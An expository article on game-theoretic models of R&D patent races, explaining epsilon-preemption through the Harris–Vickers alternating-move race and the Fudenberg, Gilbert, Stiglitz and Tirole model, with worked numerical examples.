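# Deterministic research races and the epsilon-preemption result

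## What a research race is and when a small lead ends it

A research race is a contest in which the first firm to finish a piece of research takes a prize, often a patent, and the others lose what they spent. Economists built many game-theoretic models of such races around 1980. In the solution to some of these models, a firm with an arbitrarily small head start causes every rival to give up at once, so there is no contest. This outcome is called epsilon-preemption, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity.

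Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of work on competition and innovation, compares the leading firm to the leading boat in a sailing race. The boat in front can block the wind of the boats behind. It only has to keep them from passing, so it does not need more sail to extend its lead. If we add that every minute on the water costs money and only the first boat home earns anything, a skipper who knows he cannot pass does best to turn back immediately, however small the gap.

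### Prize, cost and experience

The contest is a race because finishing first earns more than finishing second. Grossman and Shapiro (1985) point out in *Dynamic R&D Competition* that second-place finishers may earn nothing if the discovery is patentable and nobody can invent around the patent. Some models give imitators a smaller prize. In either case, research spending is a sunk cost, meaning that a firm that quits cannot recover it. At each moment, a sensible firm therefore weighs only the costs and chances still ahead.

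Past research may still matter through what the firm learned from it. A firm's experience is its stock of past research, which determines how close the firm is to the invention or how likely it is to make the invention now. The firm with more experience is the leader, and the other is the follower. In a deterministic race, a known amount of progress is sure to produce the invention, and the first firm to accumulate that amount wins. Where discovery depends partly on chance, experience affects the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a firm makes the discovery now, given that it has not yet made it.

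In a hypothetical case, the prize is worth $100 million and a firm's hazard rate is 5% a year, so its research currently earns $5 million a year on average. If its laboratory costs $8 million a year, the firm is losing money. It may accept the early losses as an investment, because each year of work adds experience, which raises the hazard rate, and above 8% the research earns more than the laboratory costs.

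### Working backward from the end

Whether a follower should stay in the race depends on what the leader will do later, which depends on what the follower will do. Game theorists solve this problem by working backward from the end. In a simple example, two firms each have two months of work left. The first month costs each firm 5 (millions, say) and cannot produce the discovery. The second month might produce it, and the table gives each firm's expected gain from that month after costs. The leader's figures are slightly better because it has slightly more experience.

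| Expected gain in the second month | Rival has quit | Rival is still in |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | +9 | +1 |
| Follower | +7 | −1 |

In the second month, the leader works whatever the follower does, because its payoff is positive either way. The follower would lose 1 by continuing, so it quits. In the first month, the follower can foresee that if it pays 5 now, it will quit a month later and get nothing in return, so it quits immediately. The leader pays its 5, continues alone and expects a net gain of 4.

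The follower cannot credibly threaten to stay to the end whatever the leader does. A leader that believed the threat would expect to lose 4 by staying (a gain of 1 in the second month less 5 in the first), so it would leave, and the follower would then expect to make 2. Neither firm could do better by changing only its own plan. But if the leader ignored the threat and both firms reached the second month, the follower would lose 1 by staying and nothing by leaving.

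A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each firm's plan is its best reply from every point the race could reach, which rules out empty threats. Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965, and the argument about small leads depends on it. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) remark in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that without it preemption is too easy, since even followers can then preempt leaders. Most earlier work on patent races had let firms fix their whole path of spending at the start, which in effect allows a follower to commit to a threat it would not otherwise carry out.

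In some races, the same backward reasoning leads a firm to enter and drop out only when its rival pulls ahead. Grossman and Shapiro find this for some values of the prize and the costs in a race with two stages of research, where two equal firms start together and each can see when the other completes the first stage. They first consider the case where both firms have reached the last stage, then the case where only one has, and then the start of the race.

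### Room for one

In the two-month example, a leader researching alone for both months expects to make 4, and a follower researching alone expects to make 2. If both firms stay to the end, the leader expects to lose 4 and the follower 6. The example therefore meets the room-for-one condition, which holds when research to the end is profitable for one firm alone but unprofitable for each of two firms that both stay in. Economists also call such a race a natural monopoly.

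Both halves of the condition are necessary, because nobody would start if research lost money even for a lone firm, and no lead would deter a rival if both firms could profit. For example, a larger prize could change the right-hand column of the table to +8 for the leader and +6 for the follower. The follower is still behind and less likely to win, but it stays because it expects a net gain of 1 after paying for the first month, and more if the leader leaves. Fudenberg and colleagues call research a dominant strategy in this case, meaning that it is best whatever the rival does, and preemption is impossible.

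The condition depends on the size of the prize relative to the cost of pursuing it, and it fails if the prize is large enough. It also describes the race as seen from the start. Two firms that had somehow both got through the losing stretch might each find it worth continuing, whatever the other did. An early lead matters because the follower still has to pay for that stretch.

### Races in which nobody can be ahead

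Many models of research races before 1983 could not produce epsilon-preemption because they did not allow a firm to take a lead. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure And Innovation*, each firm makes a single investment at the outset, which determines its constant hazard rate, *h*. The chance that the firm has made the discovery by time *t* is then 1 − e^(−*ht*), the exponential distribution. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, kept the same race but specified the costs of research differently.

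The exponential distribution is memoryless. In these models, a firm that has done research for ten years without success is no closer to the discovery than a firm that started this morning and spends as much, just as a hundred throws of a die without a six do not make a six more likely on the next throw.

Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, is the most instructive case, since the firms in her model accumulate knowledge at a rate they choose. But she assumes that each additional piece of knowledge is equally likely to bring success, so a firm's hazard rate depends on how fast it is learning now, not on how much it has learned. In equilibrium, the firms' effort varies only with the date, regardless of either firm's stock of knowledge.

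A formula from Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, puts the two kinds of race side by side. He writes a firm's hazard rate as

*h* = λ*u* + γ*z*^ψ

where *u* is the firm's present effort and *z* its accumulated knowledge. The number λ sets how much present effort counts, γ sets how much past work counts, and ψ sets whether further knowledge brings growing or shrinking returns. With γ at zero, past work drops out and the race is Reinganum's. With λ at zero only past work counts, which is how Fudenberg and colleagues set up their first example: current spending is worth something to the firm solely because it adds to the stock.

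Memoryless models are still useful for other questions, such as how spending changes when more firms enter. Loury found that each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, although the discovery comes sooner. Reinganum found that each firm's effort rises with more rivals if patent protection is perfect. Neither result addresses whether a lead deters rivals. Grossman and Shapiro complained that earlier analyses of this type had "no notion of progress or leadership", since all firms are level until the competition suddenly ends. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) still describes memoryless innovation as a frequent assumption in dynamic models of patent races.

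### Overtaking and getting lucky

At the opposite extreme, the slightest advantage decided the race in two deterministic models, by Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) and Gilbert and Newbery (1982). In the second, the firm that invests most is certain to win the patent, as the highest bidder wins an auction, and an established monopolist can outbid a newcomer because it has more to lose. Gilbert's survey distinguishes this mechanism from preemption by a head start, where the two firms may value the prize equally and the leader's only advantage is that it will still be ahead if challenged. The 1983 paper by Drew Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Jean Tirole named this "striking absence of competition" epsilon-preemption.

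Fudenberg and colleagues argue that whether a small lead is decisive depends on whether the follower can leapfrog the leader. A certain outcome rules out leapfrogging, but so can other conditions, so adding randomness does not necessarily bring followers back into the race. In their first example, discovery is random and either firm may win. Both firms work at the same fixed pace, however, so the one that started first always has more experience and a higher hazard rate. Under the room-for-one condition, the later firm drops out at once, however short the head start.

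The argument here depends on the difference between leapfrogging and winning by luck. A follower leapfrogs when it overtakes the leader in accumulated progress, and it wins by luck when it makes the discovery while still behind. Suppose that early in a race the leader's hazard rate is 10.1% a year and the follower's is 10%. If the discovery came at this moment, the chance that it would be the follower's is 100 in 201, or just under one half. Even odds this close are not enough to keep the follower in the race if it can never improve on them. It would always be the worse placed of two firms in a race that is profitable for only one, and the leader, knowing this, would have no reason to yield. In the authors' words, followers "must have some hope of becoming the favorite to remain active."

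A follower can also leapfrog the leader through luck before the race ends. If a project requires a preliminary invention, a follower that happens to make it first becomes the firm closer to the prize. A follower can overtake without luck if the leader learns of its work only after a delay. In such races, Fudenberg and colleagues find outcomes between the two extremes, in which firms that are nearly level compete hard and a firm that falls far enough behind gives up. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, finds a similar pattern in a contest where players can choose risky moves as well as steady progress. The follower quits once the lead is substantial, but before that it gambles on catching up, however poor the odds.

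Epsilon-preemption does not require certainty, though later writers have tended to link the two. Doraszelski lists the 1983 paper among deterministic races, which fits its third example but not its first. Gilbert himself writes in his survey that preemption is less likely when discovery is uncertain, because a firm that is ahead cannot guarantee a win. This is a fair rule of thumb, since the accidents that make discovery uncertain often also change the order of the firms. But in the paper's first example, the rival leaves even though the leader cannot guarantee a win.

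The mechanism is easiest to see in a race with no randomness. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) studied such a race between two players for a single indivisible prize. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as it would without a rival.

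## Races with certain outcomes and full information

Harris and Vickers designed their race because they were dissatisfied with earlier deterministic models, which gave each firm a single decision. Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), explains what was wrong with those models and gives a fuller account of the new one. Firms have full information in both the earlier models and the new one. Each knows what the prize is worth to its rival and how well the rival turns money into progress. If the race unfolds over time, each also knows how much progress the rival has made.

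### One bid each

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, assume that a firm invents sooner if it spends more, so the firm that spends the most wins. The losers do not recover what they spent.

Suppose the patent is worth 100 to each of two firms, and both must choose their spending at the same time. The race then has no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning none in which each firm settles on one definite amount. If one firm plans to spend 60, the other does best to spend slightly more, and the first firm then wastes its money. Equal bids below 100 are unstable because either firm could add a small sum and take the whole prize. If one firm plans to spend the full 100, its rival does best to spend nothing, but then the first firm should have spent almost nothing too.

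It does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each firm draws its spending at random. With *n* firms and a prize worth *V*, the chance that a firm spends *x* or less is (*x*/*V*)^(1/(*n*−1)). With two firms and a prize worth 100, every amount from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A firm that spends 30 then wins 30% of the time, so its average winnings equal its spending, and the same holds for any other amount. Rasmusen (2003), in *Entry*, works through the case of three firms and points out that their combined spending equals the value of the patent on average. Unlike in preemption, every firm competes and none expects a profit.

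The outcome changes if one firm commits first. A first mover that values the patent at 100 must spend the full 100 to keep out a rival that values it equally, so it wins the patent but makes no profit.

A firm with more to gain from a patent is willing to spend more to win it. Suppose a monopolist will earn 100 if it keeps its market to itself, while each firm will earn 30 if a challenger wins the patent and enters. The challenger will spend up to 30. The monopolist will spend up to 70, the difference between keeping the market and sharing it. The monopolist has the stronger incentive whenever one firm alone earns more than two competitors earn together, and Gilbert and Newbery's result rests on this condition.

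If the monopolist commits first, it spends 30 and the challenger stays out. If the challenger commits first, it spends nothing, because the monopolist would top any bid the challenger could afford, and the monopolist then gets the patent for almost nothing. The monopolist wins either way but would much rather go second. Vickers calls it "unfortunate that second move should be advantageous in a model of a race." Gilbert and Newbery avoid the problem by letting only the winner pay, as in an ordinary auction, but in real research the losers don't get their money back.

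The monopolist's advantage is also weaker if any one of several patents would let the challenger in, because the monopolist then has to outbid it on all of them. In the example, it can afford two patents (60) but not three (90). Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, considers the case where the winner can sell or license the patent. Both firms are then bidding for the same thing, the price the patent would fetch, so the firm that is better at research wins.

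Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, made the invention uncertain and found that the monopolist is less likely to win than the challenger if the invention is radical enough. The monopolist already earns profits that the invention would replace, so it has less reason to hurry. Vickers thinks Reinganum attributes too much of her result to chance. Gilbert and Newbery replied with an example in which the outcome is certain and the firms bid simultaneously. The challenger is still more likely to win, so the order of moves explains much of the disagreement.

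In a one-bid race, no firm can have a head start or give up after noticing that it is behind. To study either, a model must let firms act more than once.

### Taking turns

Harris and Vickers place two firms at known distances from a finishing line, *X* for firm A and *Y* for firm B. The firms take turns choosing how much to spend. Spending *a* moves a firm *w*(*a*) closer to the line, where *w* rises with *a* and *w*(0) = 0. The first firm to reach the line wins a prize, which is worth *V*_A to A and *V*_B to B.

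The firms also prefer to have money sooner. A sum that arrives one turn later is worth only a fraction ρ of its face value, and economists call ρ the discount factor. If A wins on its *k*-th turn, its payoff is

ρ^(*k*−1) *V*_A − (*a*₁ + ρ*a*₂ + … + ρ^(*k*−1) *a*_*k*)

and if it loses, it is left with its costs alone. The race has no fixed length, so the firms' own choices determine how long it lasts.

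The model does not need mixed strategies because each firm always knows its rival's last move. Fudenberg and colleagues needed them in their own deterministic race, where both firms move at once.

Osborne (2004), in the textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, solves a small version of the race in which players move in whole steps. The prize is worth between 6 and 7, one step costs 1, and two steps taken together cost 4. If both players are within two steps of the finish line, whoever moves first finishes at once. If one player is two steps away and the other is three, the player farther back cannot finish in one turn, and if it moves closer, its rival finishes on the next turn. It therefore stays where it is, and its rival finishes one step at a time for a total cost of 2.

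The first mover deters its rival by threatening to hurry, and Osborne shows why this threat is credible even when carrying it out leads to a loss. Suppose both players are four steps from the finish. The first mover takes two steps at a cost of 4, which should make the other player give up. If the other player takes two steps anyway, the first mover has to pay another 4 to finish at once. It will then have spent 8 on a prize worth less than 7. But since the first 4 is already spent, paying 4 more to win at least 6 is better than stopping.

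### Safety zones and trigger zones

The general solution uses a series of critical distances for each firm, which Vickers calls *C*₁, *C*₂, *C*₃ and so on for firm A. *C*₁ is the farthest A could travel in one turn without spending more than the prize is worth. *C*₂ is the farthest A could be from the finish line and still break even when its first turn has to bring it within *C*₁ of the line. Each later distance is defined in the same way from the one before it, so for *C*₃ the first turn has to bring A within *C*₂ of the line.

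To calculate them, we need the value of a free run, written Ω_A(*X*). This is what A would gain from distance *X* if it had no rival and could choose its own pace. Then

*C*₁ = *w*_A(*V*_A)

*C*_*n*+1 = *C*_*n* + *w*_A(ρ_A Ω_A(*C*_*n*))

The second line means that A will spend now up to the full value of the free run that starts next turn. Firm B has a series, *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on, calculated the same way from B's own figures. Each series describes one firm in isolation, and we account for the rivalry only when we compare the two.

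Harris and Vickers prove that the race has four possible outcomes:

- If, for some *n*, A is within *C*_*n* and B is beyond *D*_*n*, A wins and spends exactly what it would spend if B did not exist. B never spends anything. Vickers calls this A's safety zone.
- If B is within *D*_*n* and A is beyond *C*_*n*, the race is in B's safety zone and the same holds with the firms reversed.
- If A is between *C*_*n* and *C*_*n*+1 while B is between *D*_*n* and *D*_*n*+1 (with *C*₀ and *D*₀ both at the line), the race is in a trigger zone. The firm whose turn it is wins. Its first move has to bring it to within *C*_*n* or *D*_*n* of the line, and after that it runs as if alone. The other firm never spends anything.
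- If each firm is beyond all its critical distances, neither moves.

The proof starts at the finishing line and works outward. Suppose A is within *C*₁ and B is within *D*₁. The firm whose turn it is can afford to finish now, and if it does not, the other will finish on the next turn. So it finishes, which makes this area the first trigger zone.

If A is still within *C*₁ but B is beyond *D*₁, B cannot finish in one turn without spending more than the prize is worth. To win in several turns, B would have to stop within *D*₁ while A took its turn, and A would then finish. B therefore cannot win, so it spends nothing, and A can ignore it. These positions form the first part of A's safety zone, and the same argument with the firms reversed gives the first part of B's.

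Now suppose A is between *C*₁ and *C*₂ and B is between *D*₁ and *D*₂. The firm whose turn it is can afford to jump into its own safety zone, from which it is sure to win. If it waits, its rival will jump first. These positions therefore form a second trigger zone. The same argument can be repeated with this zone in place of the first, and so on outward for as long as the critical distances keep growing. Vickers notes that the reasoning extends to any number of firms.

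### A worked example

Let both firms value the prize at 100 and have a discount factor of 0.9, and let *w*(*a*) = √*a*. Covering a distance *d* in one turn then costs *d*², so doubling the distance quadruples the cost.

*C*₁ is √100, or 10. *C*₂ depends on the value of a free run from 10. A lone firm that finished in one turn would spend the whole prize. After discounting, it would gain 42.6 by finishing in two turns, 51.1 in three, 51.7 in four and 49.6 in five, so it takes four, with strides of about 2.1, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.9. A run worth 51.7 that starts next turn is worth 46.5 now, so the firm would pay up to 46.5 to secure it, enough for a stride of √46.5, or 6.8. *C*₂ is therefore 10 + 6.8, or 16.8. The next few distances are found in the same way.

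| Critical distance | Distance from the line | Value of a free run from there |
|---|---|---|
| *C*₁ | 10.0 | 51.7 |
| *C*₂ | 16.8 | 24.3 |
| *C*₃ | 21.5 | 11.4 |
| *C*₄ | 24.7 | 5.3 |

The series approaches 31.6 but never reaches it. From that distance or farther, even a firm with no rival would not start.

Now suppose one firm is 9.9 from the finish and the other is 10.1. The follower would have to pay 102 to finish in a single turn, which is more than the prize is worth. If it moves a shorter distance, the leader can finish on the next turn for 98 or less. So the follower gives up, although it is only 2% behind, and the leader finishes in four turns, spending about 25 in total and gaining 52.

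The follower could still hurt the leader. After the leader's first stride takes it to 7.8, the follower could pay 0.04 to move from 10.1 to 9.9. Both firms would then be in the trigger zone, and the leader would have to finish immediately, at a cost of 61. But the follower would still lose and would be 0.04 poorer, so a firm that cares only about its own profit does not make this move.

A much larger lead does not determine the winner when one firm is at 8 and the other is at 9.9. Both are within 10, so whichever firm moves first wins. If the firm at 9.9 moves first, it pays 98 for a net gain of 2. If the firm at 8 moves first, it pays 64 for a net gain of 36, although with no rival it could have taken three turns and gained 62.

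Rivalry affects the winner less when the firms are farther from the finish. If they are at 12 and 14 and the one at 14 moves first, it takes a stride of 4 at a cost of 16, which brings it to 10 and shuts out the firm at 12. Without a rival, its first stride would have been 1.8, at a cost of about 3. Once it has passed the other firm, it proceeds as it would if it were alone. In the terms of Fudenberg and colleagues, the follower leapfrogs the leader, and by the time the leader can respond it is too late.

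In each of these cases, only one firm spends money, and a larger prize does not change this. In the earlier two-month example, where either firm might make the discovery, a larger prize kept the follower in the race. If we raise the prize here to 121, *C*₁ becomes 11. The firms at 9.9 and 10.1 are then both in a trigger zone, and the one behind wins if it moves first. But the other firm still spends nothing, because a firm that is sure to lose gets no share of the prize.

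### Why haste has to be expensive

In the worked example, a tiny lead is decisive only if the two firms are on opposite sides of a critical distance. Harris and Vickers shorten the turns to get the stronger result that any lead is decisive. The trigger zones exist because a firm can cover some ground before its rival can respond, and it should cover less in a shorter turn.

To see whether it does, let each turn last for a time δ and let *a* now be the rate of spending. A turn then costs δ*a* and brings progress of δ*w*(*a*). No firm will spend more than the prize is worth in one turn, so the highest rate it would choose is *V*/δ, and its longest possible stride is

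δ *w*(*V*/δ)

With *w*(*a*) = √*a*, the longest stride is √(δ*V*). For a prize of 100 and a turn of length 1, that is 10, as before. It falls to 1 if the turn length is 0.01, and to 0.1 if the turn length is 0.0001. No trigger zone can be wider than the longest stride, so every trigger zone shrinks to a line as turns get shorter. For two firms that differ only in their distance from the finish, the line is *X* = *Y*. The closer firm wins, however small its lead, and the other never starts. This is the purest form of epsilon-preemption, and who moves first no longer matters unless the firms are exactly level.

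The result depends on diminishing returns to speed. If instead *w*(*a*) = *a*, each unit of distance costs 1 at any speed, and *C*₁ is 100. A free run from that distance is worth nothing, so *C*₂ is also 100 and the series stops growing. Every position from which anyone would race then lies in a single trigger zone, so a firm 99 from the line that moves first pays 99 and beats a firm 1 from the line.

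Shorter turns make no difference when *w* is linear. In a turn a hundredth as long, the firm spends a hundred times as fast and makes the same progress. The race is therefore still equivalent to the one-bid race, where the order of moves and the value of the prize determine the outcome. No lead is safe, because a rival could do ten years of research in an afternoon by paying ten years' bills at once.

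Mild diminishing returns are also not enough, because progress per unit of money has to fall toward zero as the rate of spending rises. If every extra unit of money still brought at least half a unit of progress, a firm competing for a prize of 100 could always cover 50 units of progress in one turn, and the trigger zones would stay wide. Vickers calls his conditions plausible, and for most research they probably are, since doubling a budget rarely halves the time a project takes. But the result fails without these assumptions about how fast a laggard can progress when it spends as much as it can.

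### What counts as being ahead

So far the two firms have differed only in distance. When they differ in other ways, the one closer to the finish may not be the one that wins. Vickers works out the boundary between the two safety zones for very short turns and *w*(*a*) = *a*^η, where η is a number between 0 and 1. A higher η means that spending faster is less wasteful. If both firms discount the future at the same rate, the boundary is the straight line

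*Y* = (*V*_B/*V*_A)^η *X*

B wins if it is closer to the finish than this distance, and A wins if B is farther away. Suppose η is one half, as in the worked example, and the prize is worth 121 to B and 100 to A. Then B wins if it is less than 10% farther from the finish than A. If A is at 10, for example, B wins from any distance below 11. The ratio of valuations hardly matters when η is near 0, because even a firm with much more to gain cannot gain much speed by spending more. It has almost its full effect when η is near 1.

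Similarly, if B gets 20% more progress than A for the same money, it can start 20% farther from the finish and be no worse off.

Patience is more complicated. Vickers gives a straight line for firms with different discount rates too, but a straight line solves his own equation only when the rates are equal. His equation sets the slope of the boundary equal to the ratio of the strides that the two firms would pay for:

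d*Y*/d*X* = (*V*_B^η − λ_B *Y*) / (*V*_A^η − λ_A *X*)

Here λ = (η*r*/(1−η))^(1−η) for each firm, where *r* is its discount rate, so a less patient firm has a higher λ. If we collect the terms in *Y* on one side and those in *X* on the other and integrate from the finishing line, we get

1 − λ_B *Y*/*V*_B^η = (1 − λ_A *X*/*V*_A^η)^(λ_B/λ_A)

This is a curve unless λ_A and λ_B are equal, in which case it is the straight line above. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both firms and η is one half, but A discounts the future at 10% per unit of time and B at 40%. To win, B has to be closer than 13.7 when A is at 20, and closer than 8.4 when A is at 10. When A is at 1, B wins from anywhere closer than 0.98, so the firms are almost on equal terms. Impatience is a handicap when the prize is far off, because the impatient firm puts a lower value on a prize it has to wait for. Near the finish there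 is little waiting left, so impatience matters less than how much each firm would pay to win now.

Vickers thinks all these factors are likely to favour an established firm. If it can sell the new product through its existing sales network, while a newcomer would have to build one, the patent is worth more to the established firm. Experience may have brought it closer to the invention or made it better at research, and it may be able to borrow more cheaply, which would make it more patient. Harris and Vickers conclude that competition from a possible entrant may have little or no effect on an incumbent.

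That conclusion assumes that both firms know all these things about each other. Vickers considered a race in which a firm is unsure what the prize is worth to its rival, and another in which nobody knows exactly where the finishing line is, but he could not solve either. He regarded the lack of uncertainty as the model's least satisfactory feature. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) later introduced chance by using a race with a simpler structure.

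### An incumbent that only has to stop its rival

An incumbent may only need to keep others from getting the new patent, if the technology is no better than what it already has. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and the Persistence of Monopoly*, adapted their race to this case. The challenger, A, gains *V*_A if it wins. The incumbent, B, loses *V*_B if A wins and otherwise loses only what it has spent. They dropped discounting to keep the problem manageable. They also assumed that very slow research is wasteful, since a firm that did not mind waiting could otherwise finish the research at almost no cost by going very slowly.

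The race still divides into safety zones and trigger zones, but B's critical distances are now much larger. They are *w*_B(*V*_B), 2*w*_B(*V*_B), 3*w*_B(*V*_B) and so on, increasing in equal steps without limit. The challenger's steps shrink with distance because at each stage it has to set aside money for the rest of the race. The incumbent doesn't have to do this, because once it reaches its safety zone, the challenger gives up and the incumbent can stop as well. The incumbent will therefore pay the full *V*_B for a single jump to safety, wherever in the race the jump occurs.

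We can put numbers on this with one of Vickers's examples, in which *w*(*a*) = √*a* − 1, or zero if *a* is less than 1. The cheapest way to travel is then to spend at a rate of 4, which costs 4 per unit of distance. Let *V*_A and *V*_B both be 100. With no rival, the challenger would set out from anywhere closer than 25. If both firms wanted the prize in the ordinary way and turns were very short, the closer one would win. When the incumbent only wants to stop the challenger, the boundary becomes

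*Y* = 5 × (10 − √(100 − 4*X*))

When the challenger is 16 from the finish, the incumbent can be as far back as 20 and still keep it out of the race. When the challenger is at 21, the incumbent can be as far back as 30. An incumbent at 29 would have to spend 116 to finish, more than the 100 it stands to lose. It never has to spend that much, because the challenger stays out if the incumbent would overtake it.

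In the incumbent's safety zone, both firms stand still and nobody makes the invention, even though the challenger at 21 could have reached the finish line at a cost of 84 and gained 16. In the ordinary race, preemption at least leaves one firm to finish the work. If the incumbent also has some use for the patent, Vickers finds that its safety zone has two parts. The incumbent finishes the race if it is close enough to the line for that to be worthwhile, and otherwise stays where it is and blocks the challenger.

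The absence of discounting probably makes the incumbent look stronger than it is. With discounting, the incumbent should give less weight to a loss many turns away and so pay less to prevent it. Vickers tried to include discounting, but the trigger zones then had irregular shapes that depended on how many turns the challenger still needed, and he could not find the full solution.

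## Why chance alone does not save the firm behind

In the races Harris and Vickers studied, the follower quits because it is certain to lose, but in the first example of the 1983 paper by Fudenberg and colleagues, it quits even though it might still win.

### The model

Two firms with the same technology and costs compete for a patent worth *V*. Research costs *c* per unit of time, and a firm can either work at one fixed pace or stop. Its experience ω is therefore the time it has spent on research, and its hazard rate μ(ω) rises with experience. Firm one starts at date 0 and firm two at a later date *t*₂, for reasons outside the model.

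As long as nobody has made the discovery, firm *i* earns μ_*i**V* − *c* per unit of time on average. The chance that nobody has made it by date *t* is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [μ₁(τ) + μ₂(τ)] dτ)

If the discount rate is *r* and both firms stay to the end, the race is worth

Π_*i* = ∫ e^(−*rt*) *S*(*t*) [μ_*i*(*t*)*V* − *c*] d*t*

to firm *i*, where the integral runs from the date it starts to infinity. The rival affects this sum only through *S*(*t*). Research loses money at first, while μ*V* is below *c*, and earns money later. A rival makes it more likely that the race will end before the profitable part.

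The room-for-one condition now becomes two inequalities. Let *M*(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ μ(τ) dτ, the hazard that one firm builds up by working from date 0 to date *t*. Research pays for a firm on its own if

∫₀^∞ e^(−*rt* − *M*(*t*)) [μ(*t*)*V* − *c*] d*t* > 0

and loses money for each of two equal firms that both stay in if

∫₀^∞ e^(−*rt* − 2*M*(*t*)) [μ(*t*)*V* − *c*] d*t* < 0

The left-hand sides differ only in the 2. If the hazard rate were constant, μ*V* − *c* would have the same sign at every date, and the two inequalities could never both hold. In this model, a race has room for only one firm because research becomes profitable with experience.

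If both inequalities hold and firm one starts first, the race has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium (Proposition 1 of the paper). In that equilibrium, firm one does research and firm two drops out, no matter how long or short the head start is.

### A race with nearly even odds

Suppose μ(ω) = ω per year, so a firm with three months of experience has a hazard rate of 25% a year. Suppose also that the patent is worth 10 million, research costs 7 million a year, and discounting is negligible.

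A lone firm takes √(π/2) years on average to finish, or about 1.25. It spends 8.8 on average to win 10, so it gains 1.2. If two equal firms both stay in, the race ends sooner, after √π/2 years on average, or about 0.89. Each firm spends 6.2 on average for an even chance of winning 10, so it loses 1.2 on average. With this hazard rate and this cost, one firm can expect a profit but two cannot when the patent is worth between 8.8 and 12.4.

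If one firm started a week after the other and both stayed to the end, the follower would win 49% of the time. Its expected prize would be 4.9, but it would spend 6.1, so it would lose 1.2 on average. The leader would lose too, by about 1.1 counting from when the follower starts. The odds do not explain why the follower should be the one to leave, because both firms would lose by staying and either would gain if the other left.

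### Why the leader never quits

The proof uses a break-even curve, Ω(ω), which gives the experience a firm needs to break even when its rival has experience ω and both stay to the end. In the example, a firm needs 8.6 weeks of experience if its rival has none, 10.6 weeks if its rival has the same amount, and 16.6 weeks if its rival has a year. A firm with more experience than this does best to stay in the race whatever its rival does, because it could only gain if the rival left.

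While both firms do research, each gains a week of experience every week, so the leader stays exactly one week ahead. On a graph with one firm's experience on each axis, their path is a straight line with a slope of 1. The leader must therefore reach its break-even point first.

| Weeks since the leader started | Leader's expected gain if both stay to the end | Follower's expected gain if both stay to the end |
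|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.05 | −1.22 |
| 5 | −0.56 | −0.72 |
| 10.4 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 11.8 | +0.14 | 0 |

From week 10.4 on, the leader will never quit. A follower still in the race at that point would lose 0.14 by staying to the end, so it would leave. Staying a little longer before leaving would not help, because the follower's research still costs more than it earns.

Earlier in the race, the leader knows that it will be alone by week 10.4 at the latest. Even if the follower stays until then, the leader expects to gain 1.33 from week 1 onward, compared with 1.36 if the follower leaves immediately. So the leader does not quit in the early weeks either. The follower can work all this out when it starts. It would lose about 0.13 for each week it stayed and come no closer to being the only firm left, so it leaves at once.

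In other cases, the losing stretch may be so long that the leader could not afford to have a rival throughout. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore use a more general argument. Suppose there is a last date at which the leader might quit. It must come before μ*V* exceeds *c*, because research then pays for itself every day. After that last date the leader would stay for good, so the follower would have to either quit then or stay for good too. If the follower could at least break even by staying, the leader, with more experience, would make a profit and have no reason to quit. So the follower must quit on that date. But the leader would not quit if it expected to be alone in a moment. This contradicts the assumption that it might quit on that date, so the leader never quits.

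This argument does not depend on the length of the lead. A follower one day behind instead of one week would break even about a day and a half after the leader, and would still quit at the start.

### Commitment and re-entry

The proof assumes that each firm can reconsider at every moment. If the follower could commit to staying until the discovery, it would drive out the leader, as in the two-month example. Here the leader would quit rather than lose 1.05, and the follower, left alone, would expect to gain 1.2.

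The follower needs to commit to only part of the race. If it pays in advance for its first eleven weeks of research, at a cost of about 1.5, and cannot get the money back, it has no reason to stop during those weeks. By the end of them it has passed its break-even point and will stay anyway. A leader that has made no such payment can foresee this and does best to quit. But the leader could have made the same payment during its week alone. When firms can commit in this way, the advantage goes to whichever firm first spends money it cannot recover, which need not be the one with more experience.

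The model also rules out re-entry, so a firm that stops must stay out. A firm that pauses only falls further behind, but without a fixed end to the race, firms that could leave and return might still follow elaborate strategies based on threats about what each will do later. The assumption excludes these strategies, and the authors say they would not need it in a race with separate periods and a fixed end.

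The assumption is also fairly realistic for expensive projects. Moscarini and Squintani, who model a race in which each firm has private information about the project's promise, justify it by the sunk costs of starting again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, give a similar reason in a model where research raises the risk of a disaster for every firm. A firm that stopped would have to rebuild its teams, infrastructure and organization, which may cost too much.

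### Small differences between the firms

The leader in the example wins because it breaks even first, but a follower with lower costs could break even sooner. The two firms break even at the same moment if the follower's research costs 6.8 a year instead of 7. A cost advantage of 3% therefore cancels a one-week head start, and a slightly larger advantage makes the follower the firm that stays. A patent worth about 3% more to the follower has the same effect.

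Lippman and McCardle's *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning* (1987) reaches a similar conclusion for a race in which learning is random. The leader never drops out if the firms are identical, but may do so if they differ in efficiency or in how much they value the invention.

The smallest head start is decisive only if the firms are otherwise equal. This result is weaker than it first appears, because two laboratories with costs within 3% of each other would be unusually alike. However, a cost advantage can deter a rival in the same way as a head start. If both firms know which of them will break even first, the other quits at the start, whatever the reason for the difference.

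### What if the firms are unsure about each other?

In the example, the follower would break even ten days after the leader. It quits because both firms can calculate the two dates, and each knows that the other has reached the same answer. Economists call this common knowledge of payoffs. If each firm's costs could be several per cent higher or lower than its rival supposes, neither can be sure who will break even first, and a one-week lead is only weak evidence of who will.

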